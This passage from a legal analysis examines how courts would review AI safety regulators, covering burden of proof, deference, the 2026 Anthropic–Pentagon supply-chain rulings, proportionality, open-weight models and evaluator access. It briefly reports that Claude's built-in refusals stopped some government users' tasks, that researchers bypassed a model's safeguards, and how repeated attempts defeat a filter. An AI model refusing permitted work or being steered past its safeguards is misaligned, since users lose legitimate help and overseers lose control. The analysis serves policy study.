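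The court must also decide which side has the burden of proof. Suppose the statute allows the institute to refuse a certificate only if the model's true success rate exceeds half. To show this with 95% confidence, the usual scientific standard, the institute would need at least nine successes in ten trials. If the developer instead had to show that the rate was below half, the model could have at most one success. With two to eight successes, the side with the burden of proof would lose.

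However, a court need not adopt the scientific standard. The ordinary civil standard requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. If every success rate had seemed equally likely before the test, six successes in ten trials would make it about 73% likely that the true rate is above half. An institute could therefore meet the civil standard with a result that reviewers at a scientific journal would consider inconclusive.

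### How a body earns deference

A body's official status as an expert is not enough to justify deference. The cases suggest five signs that its technical judgment deserves deference, and judges can check all five without redoing the science.

The body should publish its method, as Lord Justice Beatson's remark about putting cards on the table implies. It can keep the tasks secret and still publish the number of runs, the token budget and the scoring rule. The British institute did much of this for its simulated network.

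An institute's results should also hold up when others try to replicate them. When the British institute found that larger token budgets revealed greater abilities, Irregular, a security company, found the same effect using a similar approach on its own tests. That is better evidence than a joint evaluation in which two institutes use the same test, because any flaw in the test would affect both. If another competent body gets a different result, an institute can still prefer its own, but it should explain the difference.

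An AI safety body should state its uncertainty, because doing so makes its other findings easier to trust. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission won *Baltimore Gas* largely because it had described the ways its assumption might fail. The AI Security Institute has similarly acknowledged that its estimates for long cyber tasks depend on only six tasks, which few people have attempted for comparison.

For a court to defer, experts in the relevant field should have worked on the decision. The microscope case was decided on this point, and an AI safety body could make the same mistake by asking specialists in language models to judge a biological risk on their own. If the engineers recommended a certificate and a minister's adviser overruled them without giving a scientific reason, the court would have no expertise to defer to.

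Finally, the body needs to be independent of anyone with an interest in the result. The UK government says the British institute works closely with developers to strengthen safeguards. This gives it information that outsiders lack, but when it evaluates a safeguard it helped design, it is partly assessing its own work. This is not necessarily unlawful bias, but it is a reason to give a favourable finding less weight until someone else has confirmed it.

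### Can a young science meet these standards?

An institute could object that the science of AI evaluation is too new to pass such a test. Few organisations can replicate a long simulated attack, and developers may release a new version before anyone has finished checking the old one. Repeating evaluations is also expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one group spent about $40,000 on a single comparison of nine models, and that new tests of agents are noisy and sensitive to the software around the model.

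Strict review could also favour release. Evaluators with too little money or skill tend to miss dangerous abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that evaluators may be unable to get as much out of a model as a hostile state could. If courts insisted on precise proof of danger, developers would benefit from every weakness in the tests. Criminals might also use the model for months while the institute replicated its result.

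This is a good argument against treating the five signs as a checklist that a body must complete before it can act, but it does not justify accepting whatever an institute says. The commission in *Baltimore Gas* and the ministers in *Pfizer* won on incomplete evidence, but experts had assessed that evidence and the decision-makers had explained what remained uncertain. On its first day of operation, an institute can publish its scoring rule and admit that ten runs prove little. Replication takes longer, so a court could uphold a short suspension without it and expect more evidence if the institute wanted to make the refusal permanent.

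Evaluators can usually get better evidence about network attacks by spending more on testing. The AI Security Institute has released a tool that keeps running tests until its estimate is precise enough, which is more sensible than always stopping at ten tests. The objection is harder to answer for biological weapons, because no responsible evaluator would let a model help someone make a dangerous virus to see whether it worked. A court would have to accept indirect evidence indefinitely, such as whether the model can plan the work or correct a specialist's mistakes, and rely more on the evaluators' independence and their candour about what they had not tested.

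## Deference on national security: two rulings on Anthropic

Courts defer to officials more on national security than on science, and for partly different reasons. An official who calls an AI model dangerous may be making a scientific claim, a security claim or both, so a judge has to determine which before deciding how far to defer.

### Why judges defer more on security

On scientific questions, judges defer mainly to officials' expertise, which a claimant's own experts can test. On security questions, officials may also have information that they cannot reveal without exposing a source, so the claimant's experts cannot check it. Officials also have to predict what hostile people will do, and people may die if they are wrong. But the main difference is that defence is constitutionally the executive's responsibility. That is a reason to defer even if a minister knows no more about the subject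 than the judge, but it is not a reason to accept a mistaken account of how a computer system works.

The leading American case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that an employment appeals board could not review the merits of the refusal, because it was up to the agency responsible for protecting secrets to predict whether someone might compromise them.

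English judges draw a similar line. In *Home Secretary v Rehman* (2001), the Home Secretary wanted to deport a Pakistani imam who he believed was supporting Islamist militants in the Indian subcontinent. A specialist tribunal allowed the imam's appeal, partly because it thought "national security" covered only threats aimed at Britain. The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Hoffmann said that judges decide what the phrase means and can check whether a minister's factual claims have a basis in evidence, but that ministers decide whether a deportation serves national security. In a postscript after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he added that such decisions need the legitimacy of elected government.

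The UK Supreme Court followed *Rehman* in *R (Begum) v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2021). Shamima Begum had left London at 15 to join Islamic State in Syria, and the Home Secretary had removed her British citizenship. The Court of Appeal ordered the government to let her return to argue her appeal, reasoning that the authorities could manage any danger she posed. The Supreme Court reversed that order because the Court of Appeal had substituted its own assessment of the danger without evidence to support it. The tribunal hearing her appeal could still overturn a decision that was irrational or rested on findings the evidence could not reasonably support.

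Suppose that, in the invented case, a minister refused the certificate because a hostile state would probably steal the model. An English court would decide for itself whether the statute allowed a refusal on that ground, and it could check whether the model had succeeded in six of ten runs. But it would be very reluctant to question the minister's prediction about the hostile state.

Courts can block a national security decision that has almost no evidence to support it. In January 2021 the US Department of Defense listed Xiaomi, the smartphone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Officials relied on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award to its founder for helping to build Chinese socialism. In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), a federal judge in Washington pointed out that both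 technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that hundreds of entrepreneurs had received the award. He held that the listing was probably arbitrary and suspended it, and the department agreed to drop it two months later. The same judge also granted Luokung an injunction.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The two 2026 rulings on Anthropic concern government procurement. The Pentagon, not an AI safety institute, made the decisions, and neither statute it used lets it keep a model from the public. The rulings still matter here because they are the first in which American judges examined in detail officials' claims about the danger of an AI model. The June 2026 export directive rested on a similar claim, but no judge ruled on it.

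The Pentagon started using Claude in 2024, a year before it adopted the name Department of War. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

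In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

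On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

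The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code and section 4713 of title 41. Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under section 4713, so Anthropic had to file two cases, both on 9 March. A judge in California suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during a war.

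### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the California case on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A judge may grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the parties do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that might contain "backdoors". Two Anthropic executives responded in sworn statements that the company cannot see how a model is used, alter it or switch it off once the Pentagon has installed it. They said a new version replaces the old one rather than updating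 it, after the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it have tested it.

The government offered no evidence against this and stopped defending the claim about installed models. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version, and said it no longer trusted the company. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other developer's "black box" model.

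Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a claimant must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

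The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only when it refused the contract term. The judge was not persuaded. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also said that the danger of secret tampering existed regardless of the contract's terms, so Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

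American courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates. Judge Lin held that this latitude did not apply because Hegseth had also barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic on matters unrelated to the military. She added that Anthropic would win even under the test more favorable to the government.

On due process, the judge held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and removed its right to be considered for federal work, a combination that American lawyers call "stigma-plus". She relied partly on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about a firm that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. In her view, Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, because it could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about how its models work. She saw no emergency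 that justified skipping this step.

Anthropic also won on the statute. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed the provision in 2010 because it feared attacks through the global technology industry, and in 2012 the Pentagon said the threat came from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. The judge held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, that the Pentagon's admitted procedural errors were not harmless, and that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

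Anthropic lost its claim that the president's order was *ultra vires* under the separation of powers. It also lost some claims against agencies that had done nothing, such as the National Endowment for the Arts, or had taken only interim steps. The judge did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

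Judge Lin acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on security, but she concluded that officials' actions were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national defence a few days before he called Anthropic a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

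### The D.C. Circuit ruling

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product in order to monitor, block, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", read in light of the words around it, implies bad faith. Katsas disagreed, reasoning that the word can be neutral and that the Act covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive. In his view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks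 was manipulation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called it a "certainty" rather than a mere risk, while accepting that the company had "noble intentions".

The majority relied on three pieces of evidence. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The majority, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, said the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

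This reasoning did not depend on Michael's claim about installed models, which the government had abandoned. Katsas had suggested this at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he told the lawyers to forget about the "kill switch" because the concern that the model was unpredictable would remain.

The Act also requires a finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without a declaration that damaged the company's reputation. According to the National Law Review, the majority rejected this because the Pentagon would have caused the same stigma by ending the contract and giving the same reasons, and because Anthropic's reported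 valuation had since risen above $900 billion. The majority also reasoned that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude.

The valuation argument is weak because the California injunction had suspended the wider ban for most of that time. Judge Lin gave little weight to similar figures about Anthropic's revenue for the same reason. The "clean break" is a better reason because the military knows more than a court about how long such a review would take.

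The constitutional claims also failed. The Act normally requires notice before an exclusion but lets the secretary delay it when an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The majority accepted that the need was urgent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief that it received the notice on 4 March and the determination itself only on 19 March. The majority still thought the company had a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. By 4 June the Pentagon had ruled on Anthropic's request for reconsideration, and the exclusion remained in place.

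On free speech, the majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found that the speech did not cause the harm. The Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy and had continued to negotiate after Amodei published his criticisms. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

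Henderson dissented on the meaning of the Act. She applied the rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it, and would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to subversive or deceptive conduct. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress intended this for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

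### Differences the statutes explain

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252: an "adversary" may "subvert" a system | Section 4713: "any person" may "manipulate" a product |
| Measures reviewed | The president's and Hegseth's orders on social media, and the designation | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Record | A mistaken technical claim, then a general lack of trust | Built-in restrictions, past refusals and doubt about a military operation |
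| Officials' motive | To punish public criticism | To exclude a supplier that refused an essential term |
| Prior notice | Required, because the government showed no urgency | Not required, because the need was urgent |
| Deference | Owed in principle, but the judge tested the claim against officials' conduct | Substantial, on both the risk and the remedy |

The two courts reached different answers on whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk because they applied different statutes. One statute concerns an adversary subverting a system, which is a hard way to describe a company that openly refuses to serve certain purposes, while the other covers "any person" who manipulates a product, a much wider category. The D.C. Circuit gave this explanation for the two results and accepted that the California court had reasonably found no hostile motive on Anthropic's part.

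The courts also reviewed different actions, which explains a little more of why the rulings differ. Judge Lin reviewed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which went far beyond anything the military needed for its own systems. An angry public order could be retaliation even if a narrower exclusion had a legitimate reason.

But differences between the statutes cannot explain why the courts disagreed about motive. The same officials designated the same company under both laws on the same day, and the First Amendment applies equally to each. The D.C. Circuit concluded from the continued negotiations that officials bore no grudge against Anthropic for its speech, while Judge Lin concluded from the same negotiations that officials had no real fear of Anthropic.

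The courts also disagreed about other facts. One of the refusals that troubled the D.C. Circuit occurred in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem, and that nobody had suspected bad intent. On the operation abroad, she found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier a question. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

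Both statutes require a finding, in nearly the same words, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, so their wording does not explain why the courts treated alternatives differently either. Judge Lin observed that nothing in the record before her showed which alternatives the Pentagon had considered, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that a clean break was a reasonable choice.

The rulings differ on these points in how much they defer to the Pentagon. Judge Lin treated Michael's memorandum as a technical claim that evidence could disprove, and the evidence disproved it. The D.C. Circuit treated the question as whether commanders can depend on a supplier who disagrees with them about how to fight. Courts can properly defer on that question, and the Pentagon did not need to show that Claude was defective to stop buying it. It is less clear that courts should also defer on why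 officials acted, since judges routinely decide questions of motive and have at least as much information about them as a general has.

### Criticism of both rulings

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agrees with Judge Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But he argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential tool. This is a fair point about the contract, but it does not justify barring a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

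Another objection to her finding on motive is that she made it without a trial. Hegseth and Trump both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Judge Lin understood this as a complaint about public pressure, but they could also have meant the company's refusal to change its terms. On summary judgment, a judge is supposed to read ambiguous evidence in favour of the losing side. Michael's remark about the press is much harder to read in the government's favour.

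The D.C. Circuit's ruling has attracted more criticism, mostly for its breadth. The National Law Review suggests that a software company could now count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who do not pay or send out updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same could apply to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

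The majority could answer that meeting the definition is not enough, because the secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. Those conditions would limit the secretary's power if courts enforced them strictly. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably designate any of them. If judges also defer on necessity and alternatives, little would stop an official from designating the developer he likes least.

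The ruling also creates a problem for developers that work with AI safety bodies, because the Pentagon could treat safeguards that the British institute helped to strengthen as manipulation of the product under section 4713. A developer can reduce this problem by supplying the military with a separate version, but Anthropic did so and was still designated.

### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. Anthropic also relies on the conflict with the California ruling. Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case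 raises no legal question of broad significance.

Courts rarely grant such petitions. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take this one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. More recently, however, the full court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations, as Lotshaw (2026) reported on 2 December in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*.

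The court does not appear to have decided Anthropic's petition as of December 2026. Until it does, Anthropic has the California judgment against the wider ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement.

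## Proportionality: choosing among restrictions

Both procurement statutes in the Anthropic litigation required the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. American judges considered that question only because Congress had written it into those laws. European judges consider it much more often, as part of a proportionality test of whether a restriction suits its aim, goes no further than needed and strikes a fair balance. A developer can therefore accept that its model is dangerous and still argue that a milder restriction would have been enough.

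### The four questions

The leading British statement of the test comes from *Bank Mellat (No 2)*, the case about the Treasury's direction against an Iranian bank. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), the whole court approved Lord Reed's version, which has four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
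3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Do the measure's effects on the people it restricts outweigh the importance of the aim, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it?

Most measures pass the second question, because the authority only has to show that the measure logically furthers the aim. On the third, Lord Reed quoted the American judge Harry Blackmun, who observed that any judge with a little imagination can think of something slightly less drastic in almost any case. A less drastic alternative therefore counts against the measure only if it would work nearly as well. Under the fourth, a court can strike down even the mildest effective measure if it does great harm for a small benefit.

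The justices agreed on the questions but split five to four on the answers. A lower court had found that Bank Mellat, despite careful checks, served two organisations in Iran's weapons programmes without knowing what they were doing (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013). The majority reasoned that any comparable bank posed the same risk, so it was arbitrary and disproportionate to restrict only this one. The dissenters thought that the Treasury had good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks alone and deserved a wide margin of judgment. A developer could use the majority's reasoning to challenge an order against its model alone if rival models were equally dangerous.

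### A rational decision that was disproportionate

In the 1990s the British armed forces discharged anyone they discovered to be homosexual. Four of the people discharged went to court, and in *ex parte Smith* (1996) the Court of Appeal held that the policy was not irrational. In *Smith and Grady v United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that the same policy violated the right to respect for private life. The government feared that ending the policy would damage morale, but the forces already used codes of conduct and discipline to deal with racism and harassment, and could have dealt with hostility towards homosexual personnel in the same way.

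The European Court also criticised the English irrationality test. *Convention rights and administrative law* (Oxford University Press) explains that the threshold was so high the English judges could not properly consider whether the policy was necessary or proportionate.

The judge's role also differs. A claimant alleging irrationality has to show a serious fault in the official's decision, whereas in a proportionality case the authority has to justify the restriction and the court decides for itself whether it violated the claimant's rights. The court may still give the authority's view great weight. In the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a British businessman challenged sanctions that froze his assets worldwide because of his links to people close to the Russian government. The majority gave ministers a wide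 margin on foreign policy and accepted that a sanction only has to make a plausible contribution to the combined pressure on Russia.

Lord Leggatt dissented. He saw no rational connection between freezing this man's money and ending the war, and he thought judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to ministers on whether the balance is fair. His second point is important for AI because an institute's technical expertise does not extend to how much a developer and its customers should lose for public safety.

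### Where the test applies

In the European Union, proportionality applies to everything the institutions do. The Court of Justice set out the usual test in *Fedesa* (1990), which concerned a ban on giving hormones to farm animals. A ban must be appropriate and necessary, the authority must choose the least onerous measure when several are appropriate, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. But when the legislature or the Commission has to make complex policy choices, the EU courts generally intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

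Article 93 of the AI Act applies the same idea by requiring a measure to be necessary and appropriate. The Commission does not have to try the article's milder measures first, but it would need to explain why they would not work if it went straight to a withdrawal.

In Britain, the proportionality test applies mainly when a public body interferes with a right under the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 brought into domestic law. Companies can rely on the Convention's protection of property. A developer that has never held a certificate might not have lost a "possession", but a ban on release also controls how it may use a model it already owns. Reed (2026) stresses in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* that a court first checks whether the interference had a legal basis, and only then whether it was proportionate.

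Parliament can also write the test into a statute, as it did in the counter-terrorism law behind *Bank Mellat*. After Brexit, British courts kept applying proportionality in some fields as one of the retained principles of EU law. Parliament abolished those principles at the end of 2023, so they now matter mainly in disputes about earlier events or where legislation preserves their effect. In *Keyu* (2015), five Supreme Court justices declined to decide whether proportionality should replace irrationality in ordinary cases, because they thought a larger panel should make such a change.

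The United States has no general rule of this kind. American courts compare the size of a measure with its purpose only under particular doctrines. For example, they strike down fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offence, and they require, with varying strictness, that laws restricting speech be tailored to their aim. Under *State Farm*, an agency must consider obvious alternatives but need not choose the mildest.

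### From a warning to a withdrawal

A body worried about a model can usually choose among several restrictions. The table ranks them from lightest to heaviest.

| Restriction | What remains available | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The whole model | The danger comes from careless use, and users can avoid it |
| Extra safeguards | The model, with more refusals | Tests show that the safeguards stop the dangerous use |
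| Vetted users | The model, for approved customers | The same ability helps defenders, and the developer can check who its customers are |
| Delay | Nothing until a fixed date | Defenders need time to repair weaknesses, or a test is unfinished |
| Suspension | Nothing until the body lifts it | People are already using the model, and the danger is urgent |
| Withdrawal | Nothing, permanently | No safeguard or choice of users makes the risk acceptable |

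This order is only a guide, because how long a restriction lasts can matter more than its type. A developer might prefer a two-week suspension to a year of selling to 50 approved customers. A body can also combine restrictions, such as by letting hospitals and banks use a model immediately but delaying its public release by three months.

Suppose the developer in the invented case challenges the refusal of its certificate under the Human Rights Act. The institute would easily succeed on the first two questions, because preventing attacks on computer networks is an important aim and refusing the certificate stops criminals from getting the model. The dispute would be about the alternatives to refusal.

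A warning would not help, since the people the institute is worried about would ignore it, but extra safeguards might. If the institute ran its ten tests with the safeguards switched off, it does not yet know how the product would behave with them on. It could repeat the tests with the safeguards on while its staff tried to get round them. Even if a filter stopped 99% of attempts, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the developer would also need to show that it closes the accounts of people who keep trying.

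Vetted access is the alternative the institute would find hardest to justify rejecting, because defenders could use the same model to test their own networks. If the developer named its first customers and explained how it would check them, a court would probably find it disproportionate for the institute to refuse without considering the offer. The institute would have a good defence if it had looked into the plan and found, say, that customers could resell access without the developer noticing.

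Under the fourth question, the court would also consider how much the refusal improves safety. If three models already on sale can do the same thing, keeping a fourth off the market protects very few networks, even if the aim is important.

If the institute has no power to grant a restricted certificate, an English court would try to read that power into the statute. If the statute's wording did not allow this, the court could declare the statute incompatible with the Convention, but the statute would stay in force until Parliament changed it, and the developer would still have no certificate. The limit of half is easier to defend. Reed notes that a general rule can be proportionate even if it produces some hard cases, and that courts give the rule more weight if lawmakers carefully examined its effects when they made it.

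### Could the June 2026 directive have been narrower?

No American court would have applied these four questions to the June 2026 directive, the export order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. They are still a fair way to examine it, because the government later adopted milder measures.

The simplest alternative would have been to exempt Anthropic's own foreign employees from the start. Rozenshtein noted that excluding them might keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Officials could also have left Mythos 5 out of the order, since the reported technique concerned Fable 5's safeguards. If they distrusted some of the approved partners who used Mythos 5, they could have restricted only those partners by name.

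For Fable 5, the obvious alternative was a better filter. Anthropic says the filter it later trained sends each blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. However, the new filter blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company might have been able to send every cybersecurity request to the older model on 12 June and work on a more precise fix afterwards.

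Vetted access was possible too, since the government soon used it for both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. GovConWire reports that the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Officials have a good answer to this, at least for the first few days. They doubted Anthropic's safeguards, and an order relying on better filtering would have depended on the company whose filters Amazon's researchers had just bypassed. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which summarises other outlets' reports, says that officials had spent nearly 24 hours seeking a voluntary withdrawal and suspected that a group linked to China had used the technique. Anthropic replied that the White House had never mentioned Chinese access in their talks, and nobody has published the evidence for the suspicion. But if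 the suspicion was correct, waiting two weeks for a new filter would have been reckless, and under the third question an authority can reject a milder measure that does not yet exist.

Urgency does not explain the ban on Anthropic's own engineers, however, and it became a weaker justification as the days passed. In *Shvidler*, the UK Supreme Court considered evidence up to the date of the hearings, because ministers had kept the sanctions under review. On that approach, later test results would count against continuing the directive. Anthropic, which is an interested party, says the models that matched Fable 5 in its tests included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export order could not take away from anyone. It also says that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

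A European court would therefore probably have accepted a brief suspension of Fable 5. It would have had much more difficulty accepting two weeks in which officials granted no exceptions, unless the government could support its suspicion about China.

### Open weights

Everything so far assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers and can change or stop the service. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Authorities can order websites to remove the files and forbid companies to use them, but they cannot retrieve copies already downloaded. Users can also train many safeguards out of an open model at modest cost.

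This makes it hard to say what "no further than needed" means. With a hosted model, an institute can allow release, watch what happens and tighten restrictions later. With open weights, suspending the model after release achieves little, so the institute has to act before it knows how people will use it. A heavy restriction on open weights therefore passes the third question more easily, because most lighter restrictions would not work.

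That reasoning alone would let an institute block every open model, since an institute can never rule out an unpleasant discovery. The fourth question prevents this. Open models let universities study how AI works and let hospitals analyse records without sending them to an outside company. The institute would have to show that this model poses a specific danger that justifies losing those benefits. The *Pfizer* ruling on precaution likewise bars authorities from acting on conjecture.

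The institute would also have to consider what people can already download. AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentary newsletter, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.2 within 24 hours of the June directive, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. If an equally capable open model is already available, refusing to allow the release of a second one does little for safety.

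As a middle course, the developer could offer the model through its own servers for, say, three months and publish the weights if nothing alarming turned up, or let selected laboratories work with the weights in the meantime. A temporary delay is easier to justify than a refusal because the institute can end it at any time, whereas nobody can reverse publication. The delay would still need an end date or a test that the developer can pass, because otherwise officials could keep renewing it until it amounted to a ban.

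### How much access does an evaluator need?

Proportionality also limits what a safety body may demand to test a model. Deeper access lets evaluators learn more, but it exposes the developer to theft and the loss of trade secrets.

| Evaluator access | What evaluators can learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interface access: sending prompts and reading answers | What an ordinary user could get the model to do | Someone collects enough answers to train a copy |
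| Access without safeguards | What the model can do for a user who gets past them | A stolen password gives a criminal the unprotected model |
| Source code | How the developer trains and runs the model and builds its filters | A rival learns valuable trade secrets |
| Weights | How the model works internally, and whether further training removes its safeguards | A thief can run the model indefinitely |

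Security specialists often call interface access "black-box" and full access to the weights, architecture and training data "white-box", with "grey-box" in between. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use these terms in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which drew on 39 experts and identifies risks including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and persistent access. They recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, and only for a limited time. The study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and not regulators, but a government laboratory's credentials can be stolen just as easily.

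The right level of access depends on the question the evaluators want to answer. The institute in the invented case could run its simulated network attack through an interface with the safeguards switched off. It would not need the source code, which reveals little about a model's abilities because those are in the weights. A demand for the weights would be reasonable if the developer planned to publish them, since the institute would want to know how easily someone could train the safeguards away. Even then, evaluators could often do the work on the developer's premises, on a machine with no outside connection, so a court would want to know why the institute needed its own copy.

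Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may request access to a model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention model weights. The general wording could cover them, but a provider could reasonably argue that lawmakers who named source code would also have named weights, which are even more sensitive, if they had meant to include them.

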